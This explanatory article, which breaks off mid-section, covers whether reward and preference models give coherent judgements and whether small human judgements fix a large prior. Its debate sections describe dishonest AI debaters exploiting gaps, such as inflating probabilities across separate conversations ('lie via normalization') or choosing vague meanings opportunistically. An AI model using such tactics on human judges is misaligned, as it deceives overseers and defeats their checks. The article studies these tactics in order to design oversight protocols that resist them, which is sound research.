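# Do separately trained reward and preference models give answers that fit together?

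## What does it mean for separate preference models to be consistent?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no formula for a good answer, so they collect human judgements. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict which answer people would pick. The second model then rates far more answers than any staff could read, and the language model learns to produce answers that get high ratings. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

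The stand-in is either a reward model, which reads one answer and returns a score, or a preference model, which reads two answers and returns the probability that a person would judge the first one better. Each output comes from a separate query, but queries can involve the same answers. For example, comparing a with b, b with c, and a with c takes three queries, and the outputs for some of them restrict which outputs for the others would be consistent. A set of outputs is coherent if a single ranking, score function or probability distribution could have produced all of them. Ordinary training only partly guarantees coherence, and the extent of the guarantee depends on the form of the model.

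### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score r and takes the probability of choosing a over b from the difference:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose three answers, a, b and c, have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers a to b, 0.73 that they prefer b to c, and 0.88 that they prefer a to c. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are simpler to work with because they equal the difference in scores, which is 1, 1 and 2 for these pairs. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these differences, so the probabilities stay the same.

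Developers usually build such a model by taking a language model and adding a final layer that outputs a single number, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject. Training then pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human's choice. If answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picked a and 1.31 when they picked b. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression on score differences and concludes that the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt.

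Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and its assumptions are fairly strong. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain that it assumes every answer has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to that value, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. Reward models also have few comparisons per answer. A public chatbot arena had about 1.7 million comparisons with which to rank 130 language models, but in reward-model training each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as answers. Nearly every score therefore depends on what the network has generalised from other texts, and most of the pairs anyone might ask about have never been compared by a person.

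Developers can also skip this training and prompt a general-purpose language model to pick the better of two answers. Lambert notes that such a judge tends to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward models, but it is cheaper to set up. It still counts as a preference model here, though it often returns a verdict instead of the probability a trained model would return.

### Separate in what way?

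People call judgements "separate" in three different situations. One is when several models do the same job but were trained on different data or from different random starting points. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built 25 reward models for each task and model size by combining five random seeds for the initial training on general text with five for the later training on judgements. On familiar data, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different initial runs each chose the best of sixteen candidate answers, they chose different answers more than half the time on both the summarisation and dialogue tasks.

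Raw scores are a less reliable measure of such differences. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring layers trained on the same data over one frozen language model. The variance of the ten scores for a single answer averaged above 4. Some of that spread may come from each layer having its own arbitrary zero point. Comparing which of sixteen answers scores highest avoids this problem, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the top answer.

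Differences in base model or training data can also make models disagree systematically. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were trained from. According to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), reward models are also more sensitive than preference models to which answers are used in training. A reward model's score reflects how an answer compares with the others in the training pool, so a different pool can yield a different score. A preference model takes both answers as input and, in the ideal case, its judgment does not depend on the pool.

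Separate models can also judge different attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Two such models can rank a pair of answers in opposite orders without contradicting each other, because they measure different things. Alternatively, one model can weigh everything, and according to Lambert in *Lecture 8*, its single score then has to reflect honesty, tone, format, length, taste, and the annotator's psychology and culture. Either design can run into problems when the weight given to each aspect changes from one comparison to the next. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, gives this as a cause of systematic cycles, in which a beats b on one aspect, b beats c on another, and c beats a on a third.

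A single model can also give contradictory answers when people query it repeatedly and it has no memory of its earlier outputs. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studies models that watch a robot and score its progress from 1 to 5. One recording received a 1 under the instruction "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 under "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The same weights produced both scores, so differences in training data or seed can't explain the gap.

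Much of the evidence on coherence concerns this last case, which is the easiest to test because it needs only one model and a list of rephrased questions. It would be surprising if separately trained models were more consistent with each other than a single model is with itself. But this is an inference, and applying findings about one model to a collection of models requires further evidence.

### What related queries require

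Five constraints come up often. The first three apply to comparisons or scores, and the last two apply when a model judges statements, for example by estimating how likely a claim is to be true.

| Related queries | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One pair in both orders | The probabilities add up to 1 | 0.7 for a over b, so 0.3 for b over a |
| One question in two wordings | The judgement stays the same | "Name two sea animals" and "Identify two animals that live in the sea" have the same best answer |
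| A chain of three comparisons | No cycle | a beats b and b beats c, so a beats c |
| A statement and its negation | The probabilities add up to 1 | 0.6 that a claim is true, so 0.4 that it is false |
| A conditional and a joint probability | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) mostly requires a reward model to rank two answers in the same order after the same change is made to both. It starts from a stricter requirement, that the model give nearly equal scores to two inputs with the same meaning. But a change that preserves meaning may still make an answer worse. For example, a lower score is reasonable if the change puts quotation marks around the whole answer.

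Consistency conditions on chains of comparisons vary in strictness. If a model gives a probability of 0.73 for a over b and 0.73 for b over c, weak stochastic transitivity requires only that a over c get at least 0.5. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 0.73, the larger of the two earlier probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the value at 0.88, because the log-odds around any closed chain must sum to zero. A value of 0.6 for a over c therefore fits a single ranking of the three but no Bradley–Terry score function. Calling a model coherent is ambiguous unless we specify whether it is coherent with a ranking, a score function, or a probability distribution.

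For probability distributions the basic terms are easiest to see in a small table. Suppose people label answers as helpful or not and as accurate or not, in these proportions:

| | Accurate | Not accurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Not helpful | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The four inner cells give the joint distribution, which is the probability of each combination of the two labels. The totals at the edges give the marginal distributions, one for each label with the other ignored. Dividing the cells in one row or column by their total gives a conditional distribution, which adds up to 1. For example, the probability that a helpful answer is accurate is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8, while the probability that an accurate answer is helpful is 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67.

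Suppose a model separately estimates a probability of 0.5 that a response is helpful, 0.8 that it is accurate given that it is helpful, and 0.55 that it is both. Each estimate looks plausible alone, but no joint probability table can contain all three. The first two imply that the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and a response can't be more likely to be both helpful and accurate than to be helpful.

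### Coherence, accuracy and agreement

A coherence test checks only whether a model's preferences fit together. It can be run without knowing which answers are true, so passing it is little evidence that the model favors true answers. For example, a reward model that scores answers by length alone is perfectly coherent, but it ranks a long false answer above a short correct one. A model that rewards brevity is just as coherent, and the two disagree about every pair of answers that differ in length. Models can also agree without being coherent. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, two identical copies of it agree about every pair, but neither is coherent.

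Measurements also show that a more consistent model can be less accurate. Jeung and colleagues counted how often a model gave the same robot recording both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) under equivalent wordings. When the rewording only swapped in synonyms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this on 5.1% of recordings and Gemini 3 Flash on 27.1%. Yet Claude's average score was 1.00 points away from the human label, compared with 0.68 for Gemini.

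If the truth is coherent, then when answers cannot all be true, at least one must be wrong, but the test does not show which ones are wrong.

Researchers use the word "consistent" for several of these properties. *DMoERM* (2024) measures a reward model's "consistency" as the rate at which it orders pairs of answers the way human labellers did, which is accuracy. In *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023), a reward model with 7 billion parameters came close to random guessing on "consistency", which was also measured by a test with right answers and a human score for comparison. In statistics, an estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as the data grow. Sun and colleagues use this sense when they ask how many comparisons are enough to recover the true scores. They prove, under smoothness assumptions, that the error of a Bradley–Terry network's predicted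 probabilities shrinks towards zero with more data. Coherence instead concerns the answers that one finished model, or one set of models, gives now, so a method can be statistically consistent and still produce a model with cycles after any finite amount of training.

### Why scores cannot cycle

A reward model cannot rank a above b, b above c and c above a, even without training to prevent it, because that would require r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), and r(a) cannot be greater than itself. Swapping the order of a pair doesn't change which answer the model prefers either, since it only flips the sign of the difference in scores. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the same is true of systems that score several attributes and add them up with fixed weights, because a weighted sum of scores is still a score.

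A preference model that reads both answers at once has no such protection, because it computes a separate number for each pair and nothing in its form ties the number for a and c to the numbers for a and b and for b and c. The order of the answers can also affect its output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that language models process text from left to right and encode position, so they treat the first answer differently. Developers shuffle the order during training, but the outputs remain "highly asymmetric".

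Zhang and colleagues propose a model whose preferences don't depend on the order in which two answers are presented but can still form cycles. It gives each answer a vector instead of a score, and computes the log-odds that one answer beats another from a product of their vectors that changes sign when the two are swapped. In the simplest version, the vectors have length one and lie in a plane, and the log-odds equal the sine of the angle from one to the other. If three answers are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each beats the next with a probability of 0.70, and the last beats the first with the same probability. No ranking fits all three preferences, even though every pair passes the swapped-order test.

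Zhang and colleagues regard this as a strength, because human preferences may really be cyclic. Lambert names the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as the usual justification for a single reward number, but the theorem assumes transitive preferences, and he doubts that human raters satisfy this assumption. Even if each rater's preferences are transitive, the majority's can form a cycle. Suppose three raters rank three answers a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. A preference model that predicts the choice of a random rater should then return 0.67 for each of these preferences. Its predictions would be accurate and coherent with a probability distribution over rankings, but no score function could produce them. A reward model trained on these votes can do no better than give all three answers equal scores and predict 0.5 for every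 pair, which is coherent but wrong for all three pairs.

This defence works only when the three probabilities in the cycle add up to 2 or less, because each person's ranking can satisfy at most two of the three links. The vectors at 120 degrees give a total of about 2.11, so no group of people who each hold a ranking could vote that way.

Scores also protect against inconsistency less than they seem to, because a reward model scores a string of text, and a paraphrase is a different string. Wu and colleagues show that a reward model among the best on a standard benchmark reversed its preference between two answers after a few words were changed without altering the meaning. Suppose answer a scores 2, answer b scores 1, and a paraphrase of a scores 0. These scores rank the three texts consistently, but if we treat them as judgements about what the texts mean, they place a both above and below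 b.

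## Can judgements about a few statements at a time settle the probability of the whole?

Each coherence condition described so far relates two or three answers, few enough to check by hand. One proposal for training safe AI systems needs a single probability for a body of statements that may fill a library. People can judge only a few statements at a time, so the proposal depends on whether those judgements determine the probability of the whole.

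### Learning the prior

Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) starts from the problem of training a neural network to answer questions that differ from its training data. Many rules fit the same data, and which one the network learns depends on details of its design and training. Beth Barnes gives an example with dog photos in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Every husky in the training photos stands on snow, but the network must later label some huskies on grass. The rules "huskies are fluffy dogs that look like wolves" and "huskies are pictures with many white pixels at the bottom" fit the training photos equally well. A network may well learn the white-pixel rule, even though a person finds it absurd.

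Christiano's idea is to let people supply the sense of what is plausible. In Barnes's simplified version it works like this:

1. A search procedure proposes a background model z, which here is a text explaining how to recognise each breed.
2. People judge how probable z is before they look at the data. A network learns to imitate these judgements and so to estimate log p(z).
3. People take z as given and judge how probable each training label is. Another network learns to imitate them.
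4. The search looks for the z with the highest total of log p(z) and the log-probabilities of all the training labels.
5. People use the winning z to label a sample of the new photos, and a last network imitates them on the rest.

The networks only imitate people on cases like those they trained on. People reading z make the leap from snow to grass.

The total in step 4 is Bayes' rule in logarithms. If people think the wolf-like description is 1,000 times as probable as the white-pixel rule, it starts with a lead of 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. If the white-pixel rule then gives each training label a probability of 0.97 and the wolf-like description gives 0.95, the white-pixel rule gains 0.021 per photo and takes the lead after about 330 photos. An error of a few units in log p(z) can therefore change which z has the highest total.

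People can't report log p(z) directly, so Barnes suggests asking them which of two background models z is more likely and training the network on their choices. This makes the network a reward model. The zero point of its scores is arbitrary, which doesn't matter here, but their scale does matter because step 4 adds them to log-probabilities. If a person always picks the more plausible z, their choices don't show how much more plausible it is.

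A person can read and judge z if it is a few pages long. But Christiano wants better predictions than unaided humans can make, and for that z might have to be a full library, or the output of another network that produces any part of it on request. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an explanatory post written for a research training programme, argues that a large z is easier to use than to judge, because labelling one photo requires only the passages about similar dogs, whereas p(z) depends on every statement in z.

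### Huskies and tomatoes

If z is a list of statements, the most direct reading of p(z) is the probability that all of them are true. This probability depends heavily on how the statements are related. For a thousand statements with a probability of 0.99 each, it is about 0.00004 if they are independent and close to 0.99 if they are rewordings of one another.

Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, described the difficulty in January 2021. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, posted the text in 2022 as *Learning the smooth prior*, with his own comments and an exchange between Irving and Rohin Shah. Irving lists four ways of saying that a husky is a big, fluffy dog resembling a wolf, followed by "Tomatoes are usually red." He supposes that each statement has a probability of about 0.9. Any selection of the husky statements also has a joint probability of about 0.9,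 because they are true or false together. Adding the tomato statement lowers it to about 0.8 (0.9 × 0.9). Treating all five statements as independent would give 0.59.

The statements that the ellipsis stands for make the problem harder. Networks that generate text often have an internal space in which each point corresponds to a sentence, so a path through this space can lead from huskies to tomatoes in small steps. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which the sentences along such paths were almost always grammatical, and nearby ones had similar topics. Assuming that each statement depends on at most n others therefore doesn't solve the problem, because smaller steps produce more near-duplicates. Sorting the statements into separate clusters doesn't work either, because some statements will lie between any two clusters.

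In the same experiment, one path went directly from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". A list that asserts both has a probability of zero, so z may need to attach a probability to each statement instead of asserting it.

Small drops in probability can also add up to a large one. Suppose a wheel has 1,000 positions, and there are 1,000 statements about where it stops. Statement 1 is false if the wheel stops at positions 1 to 100, statement 2 is false for positions 2 to 101, and so on around the wheel. Each statement has a probability of 0.9, two neighbours are both true with a probability of 0.899, and any fifty in a row are all true with a probability of 0.851. But the thousand statements cannot all be true, because every position makes some of them false.

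### The n-way assumption

Irving hoped that p(z) could be computed from limited information. His n-way assumption is that the probabilities of all groups of n statements are enough. He admitted that he was just gesturing at the idea and didn't say how to do the computation.

Some distributions do have this property. In a Gaussian process, a family of quantities whose joint distribution is always a multidimensional bell curve, the averages and the relations between pairs determine everything else, so n = 2 is enough. Irving also mentions the Wiener process, a continuous random walk. Once we know where the walk is at one moment, knowing its earlier path doesn't help us predict its later path. He hoped that well-chosen statements could separate parts of z in a similar way. People already reason like this when they build an argument from a few statements whose connections they can follow. But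 a dishonest arguer can deliberately choose the statements badly, for example by presenting the four husky sentences as independent and claiming a joint probability of 0.66 instead of 0.9.

For statements that are either true or false, knowing the probability of each statement and each pair is not enough in general to determine the probability that all of them are true. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows this with a four-sided die and three statements: the roll is 1 or 2, it is 1 or 3, and it is 2 or 3. Each statement has a probability of 0.5, and both statements in any pair are true with a probability of 0.25, but all three can never be true together. If the last statement is changed to "the roll is 1 or 4", these single and pair probabilities stay the same, but a roll of 1 makes all three true, so their joint probability is 0.25. Mixing the two cases in different proportions gives every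 value between 0 and 0.25.

The uncertainty can be larger with longer lists. Take eleven statements with a probability of 0.9 each, where any two are independent and so are both true with a probability of 0.81. Two very different situations fit this description:

- All eleven are true 45% of the time. Otherwise exactly two of them, chosen at random, are false.
- All eleven are false 1% of the time. Otherwise exactly one of them, chosen at random, is false.

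The whole list has a probability of 0.45 in one case and 0 in the other. Judging larger groups narrows this range, as the table shows for groups whose members are independent.

| Largest groups judged | Lowest possible probability that all eleven are true | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| Single statements | 0 | 0.900 |
| Pairs | 0 | 0.450 |
| Groups of three | 0.285 | 0.405 |
| Groups of four | 0.297 | 0.318 |
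| All eleven | 0.314 | 0.314 |

The upper limits for pairs, threes and fours follow from formulas in *Exact expressions for the maximal probability that all k-wise independent bits are 1* (Berend, Ernst and colleagues, 2024). The lower limits come from solving the same optimisation problem for the minimum.

With groups of four, the n-way assumption nearly holds for this list, but only if the judgements are very precise. The probability that any three statements are all true is 0.73 in the first situation above and 0.72 in the second. A person whose judgements are off by 0.01 can't tell the two situations apart, so judging groups of three no longer rules out either 0 or 0.45. Irving thought it was hard to get calibrated probabilities from people even for a single statement.

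Longer lists of statements also require judgements about larger groups. If each of a thousand statements has probability 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is 0.00004 under full independence, but it can be as high as 0.09 under pairwise independence, roughly 2,000 times as much. In log p(z) this is a difference of 7.6, more than the lead of 6.9 that the wolf-like description had over the white-pixel rule. If every group of twenty statements is independent, a general bound in *On K-wise Independent Distributions and Boolean Functions* (2012) limits the probability to about 1.7 times its value under full independence. But few people could give a reliable probability for twenty statements at once.

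### Could a debate find the number?

Shah thought an existing method, AI safety via debate, could already handle the problem. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. The person doesn't have to understand the whole question, because the debaters narrow their disagreement down to something small. Shah sketched how this might work for p(z). One debater claims that p(z) is 10⁻³⁰, the product of 10⁻¹³ for the first half of the text and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other accepts the first number but claims 10⁻¹¹ for the second half, so that p(z) is 10⁻²⁴. They keep splitting the disputed half until they disagree about one sentence. A debater then argues, for instance, that "a husky is a type of dog" has a probability of 0.99 and that nothing else in z changes this.

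Irving replied that this seemed to assume n = 2. The debaters do the splitting, and the person only judges one or two statements. Shah answered that the last step is harder, because the probability of the final sentence is conditional on everything else in z. The debaters would have to argue about it further, quoting from z as they would from any large reference work. If that was impossible, he asked, wouldn't ordinary debates fail for the same reason? Irving said that just because some questions have a checkable debate doesn't mean every question does. Neither of them knew what the transcripts would look like, and Irving took his own failure to find a protocol as some evidence that none might exist, or at least that finding one would take work.

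The eleven statements show why the last step can be hard. Suppose the debaters are down to the eleventh statement and the other ten are true. If errors come in twos, the eleventh must be true, but if usually exactly one statement is false, it must be false. Quoting any one of the other ten leaves the eleventh's probability at 0.9 in either case, so an honest debater can't quote a single line to refute the claim that the rest of z makes no difference. With the husky sentences, one quotation would be enough. The debater could instead explain the pattern itself ("errors come in twos"), but this works only if the pattern has a short description that the judge can check.

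Shah and Irving also disagreed about what happens if the n-way assumption is only approximately true. Shah argued that a more capable system searches a larger space of arguments, so it will eventually find a deceptive one that exploits the gap. He suggested that n might have to grow with the system's intelligence. Irving answered that an approximation can have a fixed margin of error that no amount of intelligence can overcome. He gave the example of computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. If a calculation is backward stable, meaning its result is the exact answer for a slightly altered input, even a very clever opponent can't find an input that breaks this guarantee. Shah accepted this, and Irving acknowledged that they would have to understand how the assumption fails before they could know what margins to add.

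The comparison with rounding is reasonable, but mathematicians prove backward stability for a particular calculation, and nobody has proved anything similar for human judgements about z. In the eleven-statement example, an error of 0.01 in judgements about groups of three hides the difference between 0.45 and 0. A useful margin would have to exclude such patterns or make them easy to expose. *Notes on Learning the Prior* therefore proposes classifying the kinds of dependence that break the assumption. In a comment there, Irving saw two ways forward. Either the errors turn out to be smaller than the available safety margins, or developers find a way to restrict a model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret. A debate protocol in a later paper he co-wrote, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), also has to assume stability under small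 changes in the input probabilities.

### Contradictions across conversations

A debate about one question may also miss contradictions with answers given elsewhere. Irving imagines a very long closed loop of statements, of which any one debate can cover only a part. If the right answer depends on how probability is distributed around the whole loop, a dishonest debater could claim a high probability for whichever part is under discussion. Irving calls this a "lie via normalization", because the probabilities claimed for all the parts would add up to more than 1.

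For example, suppose the loop consists of 1,000 explanations of an event, each slightly different from its neighbours, and only one can be true. A debater gives any ten of them a combined probability of 5%, which sounds modest, but the loop divides into a hundred groups of ten, so the total is 500%. Irving suggests that learning the prior would have to involve sampling around the loop and lowering the probabilities if they were too high. Fifty explanations picked at random would average 0.5% each, and multiplying that by 1,000 would give the 500% total. Random sampling works well here because the exaggeration is evenly spread. If the debater inflated only a few explanations, a small sample would probably miss them.

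Irving's other example comes from the economist Tyler Cowen and concerns the elasticity of supply, which is how strongly producers respond to a change in price. As Irving tells it, Cowen holds that government stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic, and a higher minimum wage only if supply is inelastic. Irving takes this as given without vouching for the economics. A model could then recommend stimulus in one conversation and a higher minimum wage in another, and justify each without contradicting itself within either conversation. But if it gives each policy a 70% chance of making sense, its answers are incoherent, because the two conditions exclude each other and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

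Debate researchers had already developed a way to catch some contradictions. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which people debated physics problems. Dishonest debaters often used vague terms and chose a meaning only once they knew which one helped them. The researchers therefore introduced cross-examination, which lets a debater question copies of the opponent that can't communicate with each other and show the judge any conflicting answers. A dishonest debater must then either settle the details of the argument in advance, which lets the opponent attack them, or risk giving inconsistent answers.

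Cross-examination would catch the conflict over elasticity if both policies came up in the same debate. Hubinger proposed extending cross-examination to other debates, so that a debater could point out that the opponent would have contradicted its current answer if it had been asked a different question from the start. He calls this cross-examining the "zeroth debater", meaning the model before it saw the current question.

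This is close to his own earlier proposal, *AI safety via market making*. One model, the market, predicts what a person will think about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. Another model, the adversary, looks for an argument that would move the person as far as possible from that prediction. For example, the market might predict a 60% chance that the person will say yes, then lower it to 30% after the adversary produces a strong objection. This repeats until the predictions stop changing, and the developers then keep the market and discard the adversary. The adversary can also query the market about other questions and show the person any inconsistent answers. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) uses market making as a framework for groups of language models and presents it as a possible alternative to debate.

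In his comments on Irving's text, Hubinger suggests that the market itself is a kind of z, and that the adversary's challenges push it towards coherence. But he sees the same limit here, because the market cannot correct an incoherence spread over too many answers to present briefly to a person. Market making thus assumes that every large argument has a short summary, which Hubinger considers very similar to the n-way assumption. He suggests adding links to the transcript so that a person can look up more material with the market's help. In theory this lets the method answer a much wider range of questions, but he calls the practical implications very unclear.

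### When small judgements fit no whole

The small judgements so far have left several possible values for the whole, but such judgements can also rule out every value. Suppose a model gives each of three statements a probability of 0.5, and for each pair it gives a probability of 0.8 that exactly one of the two is true. Each of these judgements is possible on its own, and they agree about the single statements. But at least two of the three statements must have the same truth value, so at most two of the three pairs can contain one true and one false statement. The three pair probabilities can therefore add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.4, so no joint distribution can produce them.

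The mathematician Ernst Specker made the same point with a parable, which *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (2010) retells. A seer asks each of his daughter's suitors to predict which of three boxes contain a gem. Each suitor has to predict that at least two boxes are both full or both empty, and the seer has him open two such boxes. One is always full and the other empty, so every suitor fails. This is impossible with ordinary boxes, because each of the three pairs would have to differ with probability 1, for a total of 3. At least two of the boxes must match, so the total can be at most 2.

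In 1962, Nikolai Vorob'ev worked out when probability distributions over different groups of statements are certain to fit together, provided they agree wherever the groups overlap. According to his theorem, as Atserias and Kolaitis (2020) state it in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, a joint distribution that matches them all is certain to exist if and only if the groups form an acyclic structure. If the structure contains a cycle, some sets of distributions agree on every overlap but no joint distribution matches them all.

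To test whether groups of statements are acyclic, we repeatedly delete any statement that belongs to only one group and any group that lies inside another. The groups are acyclic if nothing is left. With groups AB and BC, A and C each belong to only one group, so we delete them. That leaves two groups that contain only B. Each lies inside the other, so we delete one, and then B belongs to only one group and can be deleted too. With AB, BC and CA, every statement belongs to two groups and no group lies inside another, so we can't delete anything and the groups are not acyclic.

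In the acyclic case we can build the joint distribution by gluing the groups together at their overlaps:

P(A, B, C) = P(A, B) × P(B, C) / P(B)

Suppose A and B disagree with probability 0.8, and so do B and C. These two judgements allow A and C to disagree with any probability from 0 to 0.4. Gluing the pairs into a joint distribution gives 0.32, but this assumes that A and C are independent once we know B, which the pairs don't imply. So even when Vorob'ev's theorem guarantees that a joint distribution exists, the judgements may not settle its probabilities.

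The theorem also helps explain why Irving's loop is troublesome. Suppose a model judges each pair of neighbouring statements in the loop. Any stretch short of the full loop is a chain, which is acyclic, so the model's answers about that stretch fit some joint distribution as long as it gives each statement the same probability in both of its pairs. A debate that examines only some of these pairs therefore can't expose a contradiction, however carefully the judge reads it. Judging every group of n statements doesn't guarantee that the answers fit a joint distribution over the whole list, because the groups form cycles whenever n is at least 2 and the list contains more than n statements.

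No larger group size is always enough either. For example, a model might claim that each of 101 statements in a loop has the opposite truth value to the next. Any 100 of these claims can be true together, but all 101 can't, because a loop with an odd number of statements can't alternate between true and false. Atserias and Kolaitis use a more general construction, from the logician Grigori Tseitin, in which any group of conditions up to a chosen size can be satisfied together but the full set cannot.

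Checking all the statements at once would avoid this problem, but the computation required grows quickly. Forty statements have about 1.1 trillion combinations of truth values, and the joint distribution needs a probability for each. Shortcuts exist for some structures, but probably none is fast in every case. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman, 2024) relates checking linked claims to Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding truth values that make a logical formula true. Computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves this problem quickly in general. A coherence check has to solve it too, because if a model gives every condition in the formula a probability of 1, its answers are coherent only if some assignment of truth values satisfies them all.

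Huntsman and colleagues also asked two versions of ChatGPT to rate pairs of claims for consistency from 0 to 10. One test used "The earth is flat", "The earth has a blue sky" and "Flat planets have red skies". Any two of these can be true together, but not all three, so a judge who considered only one pair at a time would find nothing wrong. The models still sometimes gave a lower rating to the pair about flat planets and a flat earth. In one explanation, GPT-4 wrote that these claims might imply a red sky on Earth, although neither claim was about the Earth's sky. The explanation therefore relied on a consideration from outside the pair. This is encouraging for three short claims about a familiar subject, but it gives little reason to expect the same when the conflict depends on a hundred claims.

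The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this as an open research question. In *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, AISI discusses consistency training, which rewards a model for giving answers that fit together, and says it is "unknown" whether coherence on subsets of a fixed size is enough in practice for overall coherence. It cites Irving's text there and again in *Probabilistic Methods*, when discussing the prior of a proposed AI system that would track its uncertainty about hypotheses. The loop of 101 statements settles the mathematical question, but not whether trained models contradict themselves in this way. To find out, researchers would need to know which questions to ask together. For short problems this is often clear, since a claim must fit with its logical equivalents, but AISI notes that in general the model would have to discover the related questions itself.

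## When do separately learned conditional judgements fit one joint distribution?

Irving's examples concern the unconditional probability of a statement or a small group of statements, but models can also estimate conditional probabilities. For example, one model might estimate how likely an answer is to be helpful given whether it is accurate, while a second, separately trained model estimates how likely the answer is to be accurate given whether it is helpful. Statisticians call these two sets of conditional probabilities compatible if a single joint distribution of helpfulness and accuracy could produce both.

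### Two models and one table

Let X be 1 if the answer is helpful and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if it is accurate and 0 if not. The models give four probabilities:

| Model | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | X = 1 given Y = 1 | 0.8 |
| First | X = 1 given Y = 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | Y = 1 given X = 1 | 0.9 |
| Second | Y = 1 given X = 0 | 0.5 |

Both models link accuracy with helpfulness, but they disagree about how strongly. In the first model, the odds that an answer is helpful are 4 to 1 if it is accurate and 1 to 1 if it isn't, so accuracy multiplies the odds of helpfulness by 4. In the second, helpfulness multiplies the odds of accuracy by 9. In a joint table these two multipliers are always the same number, the odds ratio:

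P(1,1) × P(0,0) / (P(1,0) × P(0,1))

Here P(1,0) is the probability that X is 1 and Y is 0. No table has an odds ratio of both 4 and 9, so no joint distribution fits the two models.

If the second model gives 0.8 instead of 0.9, its multiplier is also 4, and exactly one table fits:

| | Accurate | Not accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 4/7 | 1/7 |
| Not helpful | 1/7 | 1/7 |

Barry Arnold and James Press published a general condition in 1989, which Arnold, Castillo and Sarabia (2001) restate in *Conditionally Specified Distributions*. When each variable has finitely many values, two conditionals are compatible if and only if they rule out the same combinations and, for every combination they allow, their ratio is a function of x times a function of y:

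P(x given y) / P(y given x) = u(x) × v(y)

If a joint distribution exists, the first conditional is P(x,y)/P(y) and the second is P(x,y)/P(x), so their ratio is P(x)/P(y), which has the required form. Conversely, if the ratio has this form, we can rescale u so that its values add up to 1, use it as the marginal distribution of X, and multiply it by P(y given x) to get the joint distribution.

In the compatible example, the ratio is 2.5 times as large for X = 1 as for X = 0, whichever value Y has. P(X = 1) must therefore be 2.5 times P(X = 0), so P(X = 1) is 5/7. With the original 0.9, the ratio is 2.2 times as large for X = 1 as for X = 0 when Y is 1, but 5 times as large when Y is 0, so no single u works for both values of Y.

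When variables can take infinitely many values, u must also have a finite total. In a simplified version of an example from Arnold and colleagues, X follows an exponential distribution with average 1/y when Y = y, and Y follows one with average 1/x when X = x. The ratio is y/x, which factorises. But P(x) would have to be proportional to 1/x, which has an infinite total over the positive numbers, so no joint distribution exists.

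Separately trained models will rarely meet the condition exactly. The joint tables that agree with the first model differ only in P(Y = 1), so they form a line segment in the three-dimensional space of two-by-two tables. The tables that agree with the second model form another segment, and two segments in three dimensions usually do not intersect. Takabatake and Akaho (2026), in *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective*, describe the same geometry for models of many variables, where each separately learned conditional corresponds to a surface and the surfaces may have no point in common. If both models are accurate, both segments pass near the true table and therefore near each other.

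Programs sometimes combine incompatible conditionals using Gibbs sampling, which draws a value of Y given X, then a new value of X given Y, and so on. The results then depend on the order of the draws, as Arnold and colleagues warn. With the original four probabilities, the share of answers that are both helpful and accurate settles at 66.5% if we record each pair just after drawing Y, but at 63.6% if just after drawing X. Running the program for longer doesn't remove the difference.

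### Changing one part at a time

For objects with more than two parts, a formula that Brook published in 1964 builds the joint distribution from full conditionals, meaning the probability of each part given all the others. We change the parts one at a time and multiply the ratios. With three parts:

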